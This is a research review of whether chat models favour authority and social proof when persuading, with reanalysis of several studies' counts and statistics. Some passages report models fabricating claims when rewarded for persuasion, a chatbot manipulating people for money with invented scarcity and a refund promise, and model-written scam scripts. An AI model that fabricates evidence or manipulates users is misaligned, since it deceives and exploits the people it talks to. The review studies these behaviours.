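# Do language models favour authority and social proof when they persuade, and does their training explain it?

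## The principles of persuasion and how a chat model acquires its habits

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting how a text will continue. People ask them about health, money, work and politics, and the answers often contain the persuasive techniques that salespeople and campaigners use. Researchers have begun to count these techniques. Appeals to experts and to majorities are among the most common in some counts, and appeals to logic or evidence are in others. No published study seems to have traced either pattern to how developers train the models.

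Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much to exercise, and it answers: "The World Health Organization recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, and most adults already manage that. You cycle on Sundays, so two short walks would get you there." Naming the World Health Organization is an appeal to authority because it cites a respected source. "Most adults already manage that" is social proof because it points to what many other people do. The remark about cycling presents the new step as consistent with something the person already does, a principle called commitment and consistency. These labels describe the method of persuasion and don't imply that the advice is bad, since the same devices are as common in honest advice as in dishonest advice.

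### Cialdini's principles

The labels come from the American social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who joined salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers as a participant observer. Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* that these people make their living by getting others to say yes, so they drop methods that fail and teach trainees the ones that work. Cialdini looked for what the surviving methods had in common and identified six principles. Much later he added a seventh, unity.

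- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return what others give them. A charity for disabled American veterans put personalised address labels in its envelopes, and donations rose from 18% to 35%.
- Commitment and consistency: people like to act in line with what they have already said or done. In an Israeli study, 92% of residents who had signed a petition for a cause gave money to it two weeks later, against 53% of neighbours whom nobody had asked to sign.
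- Social proof: people follow what many others do. Households in a Los Angeles suburb recycled more after learning how regularly their neighbours did it, while a bare request to recycle had no such effect.
- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like. In negotiation studies that Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's own company, recounts, 90% of business students reached a deal if they first looked for something they had in common, against about 55% of those who got straight down to business.
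- Authority: people follow credible experts. Physiotherapists get more patients to do their exercises if they hang their diplomas on the wall.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of. British Airways announced in 2003 that it would stop flying Concorde between London and New York, and sales took off the next day.
- Unity: people say yes to those with whom they share an identity, above all family. The magazine Entrepreneur retells Cialdini's classroom test, in which he offered students a single point on a single test if their parents filled in a survey, and more parents took part.

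Social proof is also called "social validation" in the handbook chapter and "consensus" in an interview with Cialdini published by Paychex (2021). Studies of chat models borrow Cialdini's labels but not his effect sizes, so it matters little here whether each of the percentages would hold up today.

Cialdini built the list to explain why people comply with requests. He told Knowledge@WPCarey (2007), an outlet of his university, that people sometimes act for reasons unconnected with their attitudes or beliefs. The list does not include logic or evidence, and London Business School presents the seven principles as what moves people "beyond evidence and economic self-interest". A study that counts only Cialdini's principles therefore cannot find that a model relies mostly on reasoning, because it has no category for reasoning.

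Several of the principles are also hard to apply in a single block of text. A waiter can bring a mint with the bill (one mint raised tips by about 3%, two by 14%), but a chatbot can't give a physical gift. The petition trick needs two requests made two weeks apart. Citing a health agency, or saying that most people agree, takes only half a sentence. If authority and social proof do well in written persuasion, part of the reason could be that they are easy to write, for people as well as models.

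### Why experts and crowds persuade

Cialdini treats both principles as shortcuts for judgement. People don't have time to think through every decision, and following what others do or what an expert recommends usually gets them to a decent answer quickly. Rhoads and Cialdini say the habit is mostly sound. If all your friends rave about a restaurant, for example, you will probably like it too.

People are more likely to follow a group when they doubt their own judgement. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room how far a dot of light was moving. The dot was still and only appeared to move, so nobody could check their estimates, and people in groups shifted theirs towards the group's average. In a later, similar study, participants who returned alone about a year afterwards still gave roughly the group's answer. Solomon Asch then tried an unambiguous task, matching lines by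 length, which 95% of people working alone got entirely right. When five confederates of the experimenter unanimously gave a wrong answer first, three quarters of the participants agreed with them at least once. A single visible dissenter greatly weakened the group's influence.

People defer to authority when a message is complex, as well as when they are in doubt. Rhoads and Cialdini describe an experiment in which mock jurors heard a witness testify that a chemical causes cancer. The researchers varied his credentials and his language. Strong credentials made him more persuasive only when he spoke in near-incomprehensible jargon. When he spoke plainly, the jurors could weigh the evidence themselves and relied less on his reputation.

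People rely on shortcuts that usually work, so others can gain by faking the cues that trigger them. Bartenders put their own banknotes in the tip jar at the start of a shift to suggest that other customers have tipped. In a 1960s hospital study, a stranger who said he was a doctor telephoned nurses and asked them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug, and 95% were willing.

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a tax problem tend to be unsure, the subject tends to be complicated, and they often can't easily check the reply. Appeals to experts or majorities are most persuasive under these conditions. An answer that says "doctors recommend" or "most people find" may therefore influence the reader considerably. Whether that helps or exploits the reader depends largely on whether the answer refers to real doctors and real people.

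### Two other ways of dividing persuasion

The oldest scheme still in use is Aristotle's. Ethos is persuasion through the speaker's character and credibility, pathos through the audience's emotions, and logos through the argument itself. Researchers who study language models favour it because it has only three categories and covers reasoning, which Cialdini's list leaves out. But it fits the exercise advice rather badly. Ethos originally concerned the speaker's own credibility, whereas a chatbot that cites the World Health Organization relies on the organization's. A coder might classify the citation as ethos because it borrows credibility, or as logos because it supports a claim. "Most adults already manage that" does not clearly fit any of the three categories.

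Yi Zeng and colleagues published a much more detailed list in 2024, with 40 techniques in 15 families. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prints a lightly adapted version of its definitions, with 42 entries because one technique is split into three. Cialdini's principles appear in the list, but most are divided among several techniques, so the pairing below is approximate.

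| Cialdini's principle | Nearest techniques in the list of 40 |
|---|---|
| Authority | Expert Endorsement; Authority Endorsement |
| Social proof | Social Proof; Injunctive Norm (what society or one's group expects) |
| Commitment and consistency | Foot-in-the-door; Public Commitment |
| Liking | Complimenting; Shared Values |
| Reciprocity | Favor; Negotiation; Door-in-the-face |
| Scarcity | Supply Scarcity; Time Pressure |
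| Unity | Alliance Building; Loyalty Appeals |
| No counterpart | Logical Appeal; Evidence-based Persuasion; Framing; Reflective Thinking; Storytelling; Positive and Negative Emotion Appeal |

"Reciprocity" in the list of 40 means adapting to the other person's arguments or way of talking, sometimes by repeating their words back to them. Cialdini's reciprocity is closer to "Favor" in that list. If a chart shows a model high on Reciprocity, the model may only be mirroring people.

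Authority is also split into two categories. Citing a domain expert is Expert Endorsement, while citing another trusted source, such as a major newspaper, is Authority Endorsement. Citing data is Evidence-based Persuasion, which doesn't count as authority. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models follow persuasive conversations, uses Cialdini's six principles and counts research findings as authority. The same sentence about a clinical trial can therefore count towards the authority score in one study and the evidence score in another.

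Even with definitions, coders have to use judgement. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) open *Spontaneous Persuasion* with a sample reply to a student who is struggling with depression. It mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%. They label the first figure social proof and the second evidence. That is sensible, because the first figure shows the student that they are not alone, but both are statistics, and another coder could have given them the same label.

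### How developers make a chat model

Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large body of text from web pages, books, forum threads and news. In the first stage, pretraining, the network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. For a single token, this penalty is 4.6 if the network gave the right token a 1% chance and 0.7 at 50%. After an enormous number of these steps, the network becomes a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

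A model could acquire persuasive habits during pretraining because people persuade each other in writing. If health pages cite agencies and say how many patients chose a treatment, a model that predicts health pages well has to do the same. The corpus also contains advertisements, sermons, quarrels and threats, so pretraining can teach a model every principle on Cialdini's list. Pretraining alone therefore does not determine which ones the model will use as a polite assistant.

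A base model is a poor assistant. When given a question, it may respond with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Developers therefore train it next on example conversations in which the assistant answers well, using the same next-token method on far less text. People write some of these answers, and earlier models write others. The model learns the style of these answers, and a writer told to be accurate and to support claims will probably cite institutions often.

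The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same question and a human or model rater picks the best one. Developers use many such picks to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as a rater would. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. This process could teach the model to cite authorities even if raters don't care about authority itself. Suppose raters pick the answer that names an agency 55 times in 100 because it looks better researched. The reward model may learn to score such answers slightly higher, and tuning could then lead the chat model to name agencies routinely.

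Developers can apply written rules at several of these points. The rules can guide the people who write example answers and the raters who compare answers, and developers can also give them to the finished model as standing instructions at the start of every conversation. Some training rewards a result directly, such as solving a problem or, in a few experiments, changing someone's mind. The user's request also shapes the answer without any training, so a pattern in the output may not appear in every task.

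### Three questions that are easy to run together

Which principles appear most often depends on the list of principles and the set of texts a study uses. In *Mind What You Ask For*, for example, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had researchers mark each of Cialdini's six principles as present or absent in arguments that models wrote on request, so their ranking covers only those six.

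Whether models favour a principle depends on the comparison. If a model uses authority in 60% of its messages, and no other principle more often, authority ranks first for that model. But the model still uses it less than people do if people writing on the same subject cite authorities in 70% of their messages. Poungpeth and colleagues compared everyday replies from five models with popular Reddit comments on the same questions, and with replies from the same models when instructed to persuade. Many counts of persuasive devices have no human baseline, so they can rank the devices a model uses but can't show that the ranking is peculiar to models.

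Explaining why the pattern exists is much harder, and the explanations in these papers are mostly guesses. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues suggest that model families differ because of their training data and architecture. Poungpeth and colleagues go further and take the variation between developers as evidence that training data and later tuning shape persuasive habits. That is plausible, but models from different companies differ in corpus, example answers, raters and rules all at once, so comparing them can't show which of these is responsible. Yu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes mistook an appeal to rarity for an offer of benefits, and attributed this partly to tuning on human feedback and partly to the model's possible unfamiliarity with persuasion theory. They tested neither explanation, and their observation is about how a model recognises persuasion, which may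 have little to do with how it writes persuasively.

A better test is to take the same model, change one stage of its training and repeat the count. Wei and colleagues did this with small Qwen models, which they rewarded for shifting the belief of a simulated juror. Against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. This shows that reward can change how a model persuades. But Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion itself, whereas the tuning behind an ordinary assistant rewards answers that raters like. The effect of that tuning needs its own experiment.

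## What models rely on when told to change someone's mind

The best evidence that chat models favour social proof and authority comes from arguments they wrote on instruction. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found social proof in 59% of the arguments they coded and authority in 45.6%, both more often than any of Cialdini's other four principles. The strength of this evidence for a general preference depends on what the researchers asked for and how they coded the arguments.

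### The requests and the judges

The study covered twelve models from four companies, all from 2024 or earlier:

- OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- Meta: Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B
- Mistral AI: Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B

The coded arguments came from a dataset that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024) built for *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, a study of tailoring messages to personality. Each request described a reader as a man or a woman with a low, medium or high level of one of five personality traits, such as agreeableness or neuroticism. The reader had answered yes or no to a contested question, and the model had to change their mind using either "rational" or "emotional" arguments. The five questions were whether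 the death penalty should be allowed, whether gay marriage should be legal, whether abortion should be legal, whether illegal immigration in America is wrong, and whether human activity is a substantial cause of climate change. Each model got all 600 combinations.

The full dataset covers 19 models, which produced an argument for 9,171 of 11,400 requests. Anthropic's and Meta's models refused most often, and the researchers left the refusals out. For the later study, they drew a random 10% of the rational and emotional answers, 517 in all. Claude 3 Sonnet contributed no emotional answers because it had produced none.

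Four researchers with backgrounds in psychology, sociology and AI then independently marked each of the six principles as present or absent in each answer. An answer could contain several principles, and a principle counted as present if at least three researchers marked it present.

The dataset's published samples give an idea of what the judges had to read, but they may not be typical, because the researchers picked them for extreme word use. Llama 3 70B's answer against the death penalty cites the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, and a study by the American Civil Liberties Union. A judge would presumably mark this as authority. But the answer also includes the arguments that an execution can't be reversed and that a death penalty case costs about $2 million more than life imprisonment, which fit no category on Cialdini's list. GPT-3.5's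 emotional case for gay marriage includes an appeal to imagine hearing that your love is not valid, and it cites nobody. GPT-4 Turbo's answer gives tips to someone preparing for the debate instead of addressing the reader. One tip is to present studies on deterrence, and it's unclear whether advice to cite studies should count as citing them.

Requiring three of the four judges to agree filters out one person's odd readings, but it also lowers the count for any principle that is hard to spot. If each judge independently has probability p of noticing a principle that is present, the chance that at least three notice it is p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p). That is 95% if p is 0.9, but only 48% if p is 0.6. A sentence that presents a new opinion as a natural extension of the reader's own values is easier to miss than a named institution, so the rule may have undercounted commitment and consistency relative to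 authority.

The study doesn't report how often the judges agreed, so nobody can correct for this. *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), a later project by an overlapping team that used a list of 58 techniques, offers a rough guide. Experts there rechecked at least a tenth of each annotator's labels and found between 73% and 100% of them correct. The texts and categories were different, but errors of that size would matter when two principles are only a few points apart.

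### The overall count

The number of answers in this table is calculated from the published percentages, and the margin of error is at the 95% level for a random sample of 517.

| Principle | Share of answers | Answers (of 517) | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | 305 | 4.2 points |
| Authority | 45.6% | 236 | 4.3 points |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | 216 | 4.3 points |
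| Liking | 27.1% | 140 | 3.8 points |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | 43 | 2.4 points |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | 10 | 1.2 points |

The shares add up to 184%, so the average answer contained nearly two principles. The low figures for reciprocity and scarcity are unsurprising, because a written argument about abortion involves no favours and nothing in short supply.

### What the instruction changed

Most models relied on authority and social proof when asked for rational arguments. When asked for emotional ones, they relied on liking, social proof, and commitment and consistency, and most rarely used authority. The differences between the two kinds of request were statistically significant for every principle except reciprocity.

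Social proof ranks first overall because models used it under both instructions, though more often in emotional answers than in rational ones. Authority's second place depends on the share of original requests that asked for rational arguments, which was half. In a sample with more emotional answers, authority would have fallen below commitment.

So the request partly determined which principle the model used. A model told to argue rationally about the death penalty will probably cite statistics and attribute them to someone, and Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues themselves suggest that the rational answers relied on facts, research and the standing of scientists and institutions. The personality descriptions may also have had an effect. If a request describes the reader as highly agreeable, a model might well add warmth, which a judge would mark as liking.

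The researchers also wrote a plainer request, which asked for arguments to change someone's mind without specifying the reader's personality or the type of argument. They ran each version of it 60 times per model. The judges didn't code these answers, which would be the best evidence of what models choose when they have to persuade but can use any method.

For the plain request, the study only counted words. A program called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) calculated what percentage of each text came from preset lists, such as words about anxiety or causes. The answers to the plain request contained the fewest emotional words overall, though often the most anger words, and the researchers conclude that models lean towards rational persuasion by default. If that's right, models may cite authorities fairly often when they aren't told how to persuade. But we can't determine from these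 word counts whether a text appeals to an expert.

It is also doubtful that the word lists measure reasoning well. Emotional answers scored higher than rational ones on most of the indicators meant to mark rational persuasion. The researchers call this a paradox and infer that emotional prompts can produce complex rational arguments. But the result may arise because the lists for thinking include everyday words such as "think" and "know". An emotional appeal that keeps telling the reader to think about a grieving family will score well on those lists without containing much of an argument.

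### Which leads could be chance

A different random draw of answers would have given somewhat different percentages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives the standard error of a share p among n answers as √(p(1 − p)/n). For authority this is √(0.456 × 0.544/517), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so authority's true share in the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 50%. For commitment and consistency, the range is 38% to 46%.

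Those ranges overlap a lot, but that alone doesn't settle whether authority is really ahead, because both shares come from the same 517 answers. Only answers that contain exactly one of the two principles affect the gap, since an answer with both adds one to each count and an answer with neither adds nothing.

Let b be the number of answers with authority but not commitment, and c the number with commitment but not authority. The published shares give b − c = 236 − 216 = 20. In the usual test, this lead is statistically significant if 20/√(b + c) exceeds 1.96, which requires b + c to be 104 or less. The study's overall percentages don't give b + c. Finding it requires the joint counts, meaning how many answers contained both principles, only one or neither.

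b + c could be as low as 104 only if at least 174 of the 216 answers with commitment also contained authority. If the two principles occurred independently, only about 99 would, and the test statistic would be 1.25, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The real overlap is probably no higher than that, since rational requests favoured authority and emotional requests favoured commitment. Authority and commitment are therefore best treated as tied for second place.

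Social proof appears in 305 of the 517 answers and authority in 236. This lead of 69 passes the same test however many answers contain both. Because the two counts add up to 541, at least 24 answers must contain both, which leaves at most 493 with exactly one. Even in that worst case, the test statistic is 69/√493, or 3.1.

All of this assumes the answers are independent, but they aren't quite. They come from twelve models and five questions, and two GPT-4o answers about the death penalty probably have more in common than two answers picked at random. Miller shows that allowing for such grouping raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34. If social proof and authority occurred independently, the test above would give 4.3. Doubling the standard error would cut that to 2.1, which still passes, but tripling it would cut it to 1.4, which fails. So social proof's first place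 is fairly secure, but less secure than it looks from the raw numbers.

The order of persuasion techniques also seems to change with the task, which the margins do not account for. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found commitment and consistency in 23 of 28 answers about religion, authority in 17 and social proof in 9. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), commitment and social proof dominated the messages of GPT-based agents.

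### Differences between companies

The main principles in each company's models were as follows.

| Company | Emotional requests | Rational requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Commitment and consistency | Social proof |
| Meta | Social proof | Authority |
| Mistral AI | Social proof, authority, commitment and consistency, liking | Social proof, authority |
| Anthropic | Commitment and consistency, scarcity | Authority, social proof |

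Models from the same company also differed. In emotional answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo used only the principle of commitment and consistency, while GPT-4o combined it with liking and social proof. GPT-4 put authority first in its rational answers, unlike the other OpenAI models. Claude 3 Opus used authority even when asked for an emotional answer. The paper is inconsistent about Claude 3 Opus's rational answers, with authority first in one passage and scarcity first in another. It also includes OpenAI's o1 in its comparison of companies, although o1 is not one of the twelve models.

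These comparisons rest on few answers. If the 517 answers were spread evenly, there would be about 43 per model, or about 21 for each type of request. With 21 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's exclusive use of commitment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that used some other principle in a tenth of its emotional answers would still have about a one-in-nine chance of using only commitment in a sample of 21.

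Refusals could also skew the comparison. If Claude models refused to argue for some positions more often than for others, their remaining answers cover a different mix of topics from OpenAI's. Polls and expert reports are easier to cite on some topics than on others, so an apparent difference in persuasive style could come from which requests the models answered.

The researchers suggest that training data and architecture explain these differences, but they did not test this. They also did not test the remark in their abstract that developers increasingly reward models for pleasing people instead of for being correct.

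### No people and no category for logic

The study has no human comparison, so the 59% figure can't show that models use social proof unusually often. Human campaigners on abortion or the death penalty frequently quote polls and experts too. The figure also describes models told to persuade, so it is weak evidence about the advice they give when nobody has asked for persuasion.

Poungpeth and colleagues cite a finding by Timm and colleagues that models appealed to logic more often than people did, while people relied more on expressions of support and trust. Cialdini's list can't capture this difference.

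An earlier experiment by an overlapping team did have a category for logic. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) had five models write quiz hints, most of them deliberately misleading. A psychologist then labelled each hint with one of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion. The models relied mainly on logos, the appeal to reasoning, according to the summary in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion*. Three of the five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B) were also among the twelve. The two results don't conflict, because writing a quiz hint is a much narrower task than arguing about abortion, and a single label can't record a mixture of methods. But social proof might not have come first if the four judges had also been able to mark logical argument.

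## How topic and task change the ranking

In the twelve-model study, each request specified rational or emotional arguments, and that choice partly determined which principles appeared. The models in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* had more freedom, because their instructions were to convince others through strategic posts, engaging comments and persuasive arguments, and did not mention any of Cialdini's principles.

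Each run simulated a small social network in which one language model played every user. The researchers took the pattern of who follows whom from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts and discarded the names and tweets. One agent, the persuader, tried to win the others over to a policy statement, for example that the sale of new petrol cars should end by 2035. In half the runs, a second persuader argued the opposite. The agents posted, commented, liked and followed one another for ten rounds. The 4,400 runs covered every combination of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), 55 statements, five networks and two settings, with each combination run twice. The analysis of persuasive principles covers two of the five networks.

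Another model, GPT-5 mini, marked each of the six principles as present or absent in the persuaders' messages. For 50 messages, two people checked these decisions and judged 87.3% of them correct, ranging from 81% for liking to 91% for social proof. The real error rate may be higher, because the two people saw the model's decision before giving their own, and it is easier to accept a label than to choose the same one independently.

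### Shares of labels and shares of messages

The study reports some results as shares of labels and others as shares of messages. Suppose ten messages all use commitment, five also use authority, and the other five also use liking. Commitment appears in 100% of the messages but accounts for 50% of the labels (10 of 20). In general, the percentage of messages with a principle equals its share of labels multiplied by the average number of labels per message. A principle's share of labels can fall because other principles become more common, even if it appears in just as many messages as before.

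The twelve-model study reported the percentage of answers with each label, and these percentages add up to 184%. Dividing each percentage by that total gives the label's share of all labels, which is about 32% for social proof, 25% for authority and 23% for commitment. These shares can be compared with the label shares from the simulated networks.

| Model | Persuaders | Commitment | Authority | Social proof | Liking | Scarcity |
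|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 26.0% | 19.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Two | 35.5% | 23.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | One | – | – | – | – | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Two | 24.3% | 24.5% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One | 34.5% | 12.5% | 15.1% | 32.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Two | – | 20.6% | 11.7% | 27.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 25.4% | – | – | 28.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two | – | – | – | – | 9.2% |

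The GPT-4o figures for one persuader are derived from the changes the researchers report. A dash means they give no number in the text.

Commitment ranks first, or within three points of first, wherever the numbers allow a comparison. Second place is less clear. In the main text, the researchers name commitment and social proof as the GPT models' top pair. In the appendix, they first repeat this, then name commitment and liking for both the GPT and the Gemini models. The numbers are not enough to tell which is right for a lone GPT persuader. For GPT-4o, commitment and authority make up 45% of the labels, which leaves 55% for the other four principles. Since reciprocity and scarcity are marginal, social proof and liking probably both have more than authority's 19%, but either could be ahead.

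When the GPT models face a rival, GPT-4o uses commitment and authority most, and GPT-4.1 uses the two almost equally, so neither pair describes them in that setting.

Authority made up 23% to 25% of the labels in those runs, very close to its share in the twelve-model study. Social proof differed much more, at 32% in the twelve-model study and 19% for GPT-4.1 with a rival. The twelve-model study used human judges and this one used a model, so a difference of a few points means little, but the 13-point gap is harder to attribute to the difference in judges alone.

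How often the models used a technique did not indicate its success. When GPT-4o was the only persuader, messages that appealed to authority were 19 percentage points less likely to come from successful runs than messages that didn't.

### Authority depends on the topic

Changing the topic made more difference than changing the model or adding a rival. In the GPT runs, authority appeared in 81% of messages on technology policy, 78% on economic policy and 76% on criminal justice. It appeared in 7% of messages on cultural norms, where 95% used liking and 86% used commitment. The Gemini models showed a milder version of the same pattern, with authority in 63% of messages on technology and 15% on cultural norms.

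The statements being argued may explain this. One technology statement is that AI systems should need a government licence before large-scale deployment, and a persuader can support it by citing regulators, researchers and existing laws. A statement on cultural norms is that children should always defer to their parents' decisions. A persuader has no obvious agency to cite for that, and trying to sound like an expert on other people's families may well annoy them.

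But the models' own views also varied by topic. When the researchers asked each model for its view of every statement before the simulations, cultural norms was the only topic on which both GPT models leaned towards disagreement. On that topic, the persuader was therefore arguing for statements its own model tended to reject, to an audience played by the same model. Warmth might be a response to a sceptical audience instead of to a lack of experts, and the study doesn't separate the two.

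An overall percentage for authority depends heavily on which topics the researchers picked. If a set of GPT messages were split evenly between technology and cultural norms, 44% would appeal to authority. That is close to the 45.6% in the twelve-model study, but only by coincidence. The models would seem to use authority as their standard method in a study of technology alone, and to avoid it in a study of cultural norms alone.

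### Models plan more social proof than they write

Before each action, the persuader wrote a short plan, which GPT-5 mini labelled in the same way as the messages. Social proof appeared in 84.8% of plans but only 49.6% of finished texts. Commitment fell from 90.2% to 74.7% and authority by 8.6 percentage points, while reciprocity rose from 14% to 16.5%. The researchers found that the persuaders had not expressed the missing principles through likes, reposts or follows instead.

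An appeal to popular support is probably easier to plan than to write. A model can plan to show that many people agree, but its message then needs a poll, a number or a group of supporters. A commitment appeal only needs a value the reader is likely to hold.

The labelling may also explain some of the gap. A plan to "show broad support" almost names the principle, whereas the finished message may only hint at it. The human check covered only finished messages, so the error rate for plans is unknown.

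The ranking changes considerably depending on which text is labelled. Social proof is about 5 points behind commitment in the plans, but 25 points behind in the messages that readers see.

### An explanation by situation

Models in the twelve-model study rarely used scarcity or reciprocity, and the GPT persuaders made little use of them too. This may have little to do with training, because an essay on public policy has hardly any room for favours or limited offers, but experts and majorities have views on nearly every public question. If the situation explains the difference, the same model should use scarcity much more when it has something limited to sell.

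Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, collected conversations that allow a test, while studying whether a short lesson on how language models work makes people harder to persuade. Each of 274 American adults talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second was instructed to manipulate the person into handing over money for no particular cause. The third helped to book a hotel in Midtown New York and steered people towards promoted hotels. No real money changed hands. The paper identifies the model behind the chatbots as GPT-4o in the main text but GPT-4.1 in the appendix.

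GPT-4o assigned every chatbot sentence to one family of techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list, or to none if it was a greeting or small talk. One of the researchers checked 210 sentences and agreed with 88% of the labels. The table shows the percentage of persuasive sentences in each of nine families, calculated from the published counts.

| Family of techniques | Charity | Money request | Hotel |
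|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and logic | 21.4% | 4.5% | 9.7% |
| Credibility, including experts and authorities | 18.6% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Norms, including social proof | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Commitment | 5.1% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Relationship | 16.3% | 17.0% | 5.8% |
| Exchange, including favours | 0.5% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Scarcity | 0.1% | 12.2% | 21.8% |
| Emotion | 14.9% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Information bias, such as framing | 5.7% | 18.0% | 33.8% |

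The results fit the prediction about scarcity well. The charity chatbot used it in 2 of 5,078 sentences and the hotel chatbot in 282 of 1,878. A charity's need for money doesn't run out the way hotel rooms do. Appeals to credibility, by contrast, were more than twice as common for the charity as for the hotel.

The money request fits less well, because a model can invent a deadline or a favour when the situation doesn't provide one. The chatbot that asked for money had nothing in short supply, yet 12.2% of its persuasive sentences used scarcity. It also had little to give, but it used exchange far more than the charity chatbot did. One participant who paid said the chatbot had promised a refund if things didn't work out.

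A model may also leave a principle unused even when the situation allows it. Human fundraisers often set deadlines, for example by saying that a sponsor will double every gift made before midnight. The charity chatbot could have done the same but almost never did. It and the money chatbot both had at most ten rounds of conversation, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the difference between them. The more likely cause is that the charity chatbot was instructed to raise funds and the money chatbot to manipulate. Any account of the situation therefore has to include what the model is asked to do, as well as what it has to offer.

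Social proof hardly varied between the three conversations. Norms made up just under 2% of persuasive sentences in each, even for hotels, where it would be natural to mention what most guests choose. The twelve-model study's figure of 59% is much higher partly because it counted whole answers instead of sentences. If each persuasive sentence has probability p of using social proof, independently of the others, an answer with n such sentences contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1.8%, an answer of 20 persuasive sentences would contain social proof about 30% of the time, and an answer would need roughly 49 to reach 59%. The difference in counting probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the rest could come from the task, the models or the coding rules.

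### Other fundraising studies

Other work on charity dialogues shows that the task alone does not determine the ranking. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) classified turns in such dialogues using a list of 41 strategies. It found rational appeals in 8.8% of turns and credibility appeals in 6.4%, which resembles the charity chatbot's preference for evidence and credible sources. Foot-in-the-door, a commitment technique that starts with a small request, appeared in only 0.4%.

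Yet foot-in-the-door and emotional appeals were among the most frequent strategies of both the English and the Japanese donation chatbots in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026). The researchers designed the chatbots around persuasion strategies from several disciplines, which may have made them more likely to use a textbook technique.

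A model may also neglect scarcity and reciprocity when researchers do look for them. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had a model pick the three main strategies in each transcript from a list of eight that included both. The persuaders mostly used evidence, credibility and impact. With only three picks per transcript, the count would have missed a brief mention of a deadline. The list also had no category for social proof.

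### Scam messages

Scammers usually want quick action rather than a change of opinion, and the messages people write for this purpose use a different mix of principles. In *Lumen*, Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) had nine trained students label the persuasion principles in news articles, political advertisements and phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that try to get readers to act against their own interests. Overall, authority was the most common principle, at 71%, followed by commitment at 52%. Commitment was especially common in news articles, while scarcity was most common in phishing emails, appearing in 65% of them.

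These texts predate ChatGPT. People also use different persuasion principles in different kinds of text, even though nobody has tuned them on raters' preferences. This makes it more plausible that the situation explains the variation in models too, but doesn't prove it.

*Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) reports a hand count of persuasion techniques in 200 phishing emails. Authority appeared in 116, liking and similarity in 98, scarcity in 68 and social proof in only 7. The definition of authority was broad and included orders as well as references to known organisations. The 34% for scarcity is about half of what Shi and colleagues found, so counts of the same kind of message differ a good deal with the sample and the coding rules.

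*SoK*, a review of 56 studies by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that human-written scam messages rely more heavily on authority and scarcity, while model-written ones often combine more principles. The review also scored collections of model-written messages from 0 to 1 on each principle. In scripts for conversations with several turns, liking scored 1.00, reciprocity 0.85 and social proof 0.83. In single-turn call scripts, the same principles scored 0.41, 0.25 and 0.19. Scarcity was present but relatively low.

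The differences don't show that models prefer warmth and people prefer pressure, because a script with several turns is longer and gives each principle more chances to appear. Reciprocity scored 0.24 in the first turn and 0.61 in the sixth, both below its score for the whole conversation. Chen and colleagues also warn that the collections came from different sources and procedures, so the format may not have caused the differences. Authority's score stayed high alongside the more personal principles, between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the first six turns.

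The rise in reciprocity does fit the situational explanation. Offering and returning a favour takes time, which a conversation allows and a single essay does not.

### When a rival argues back

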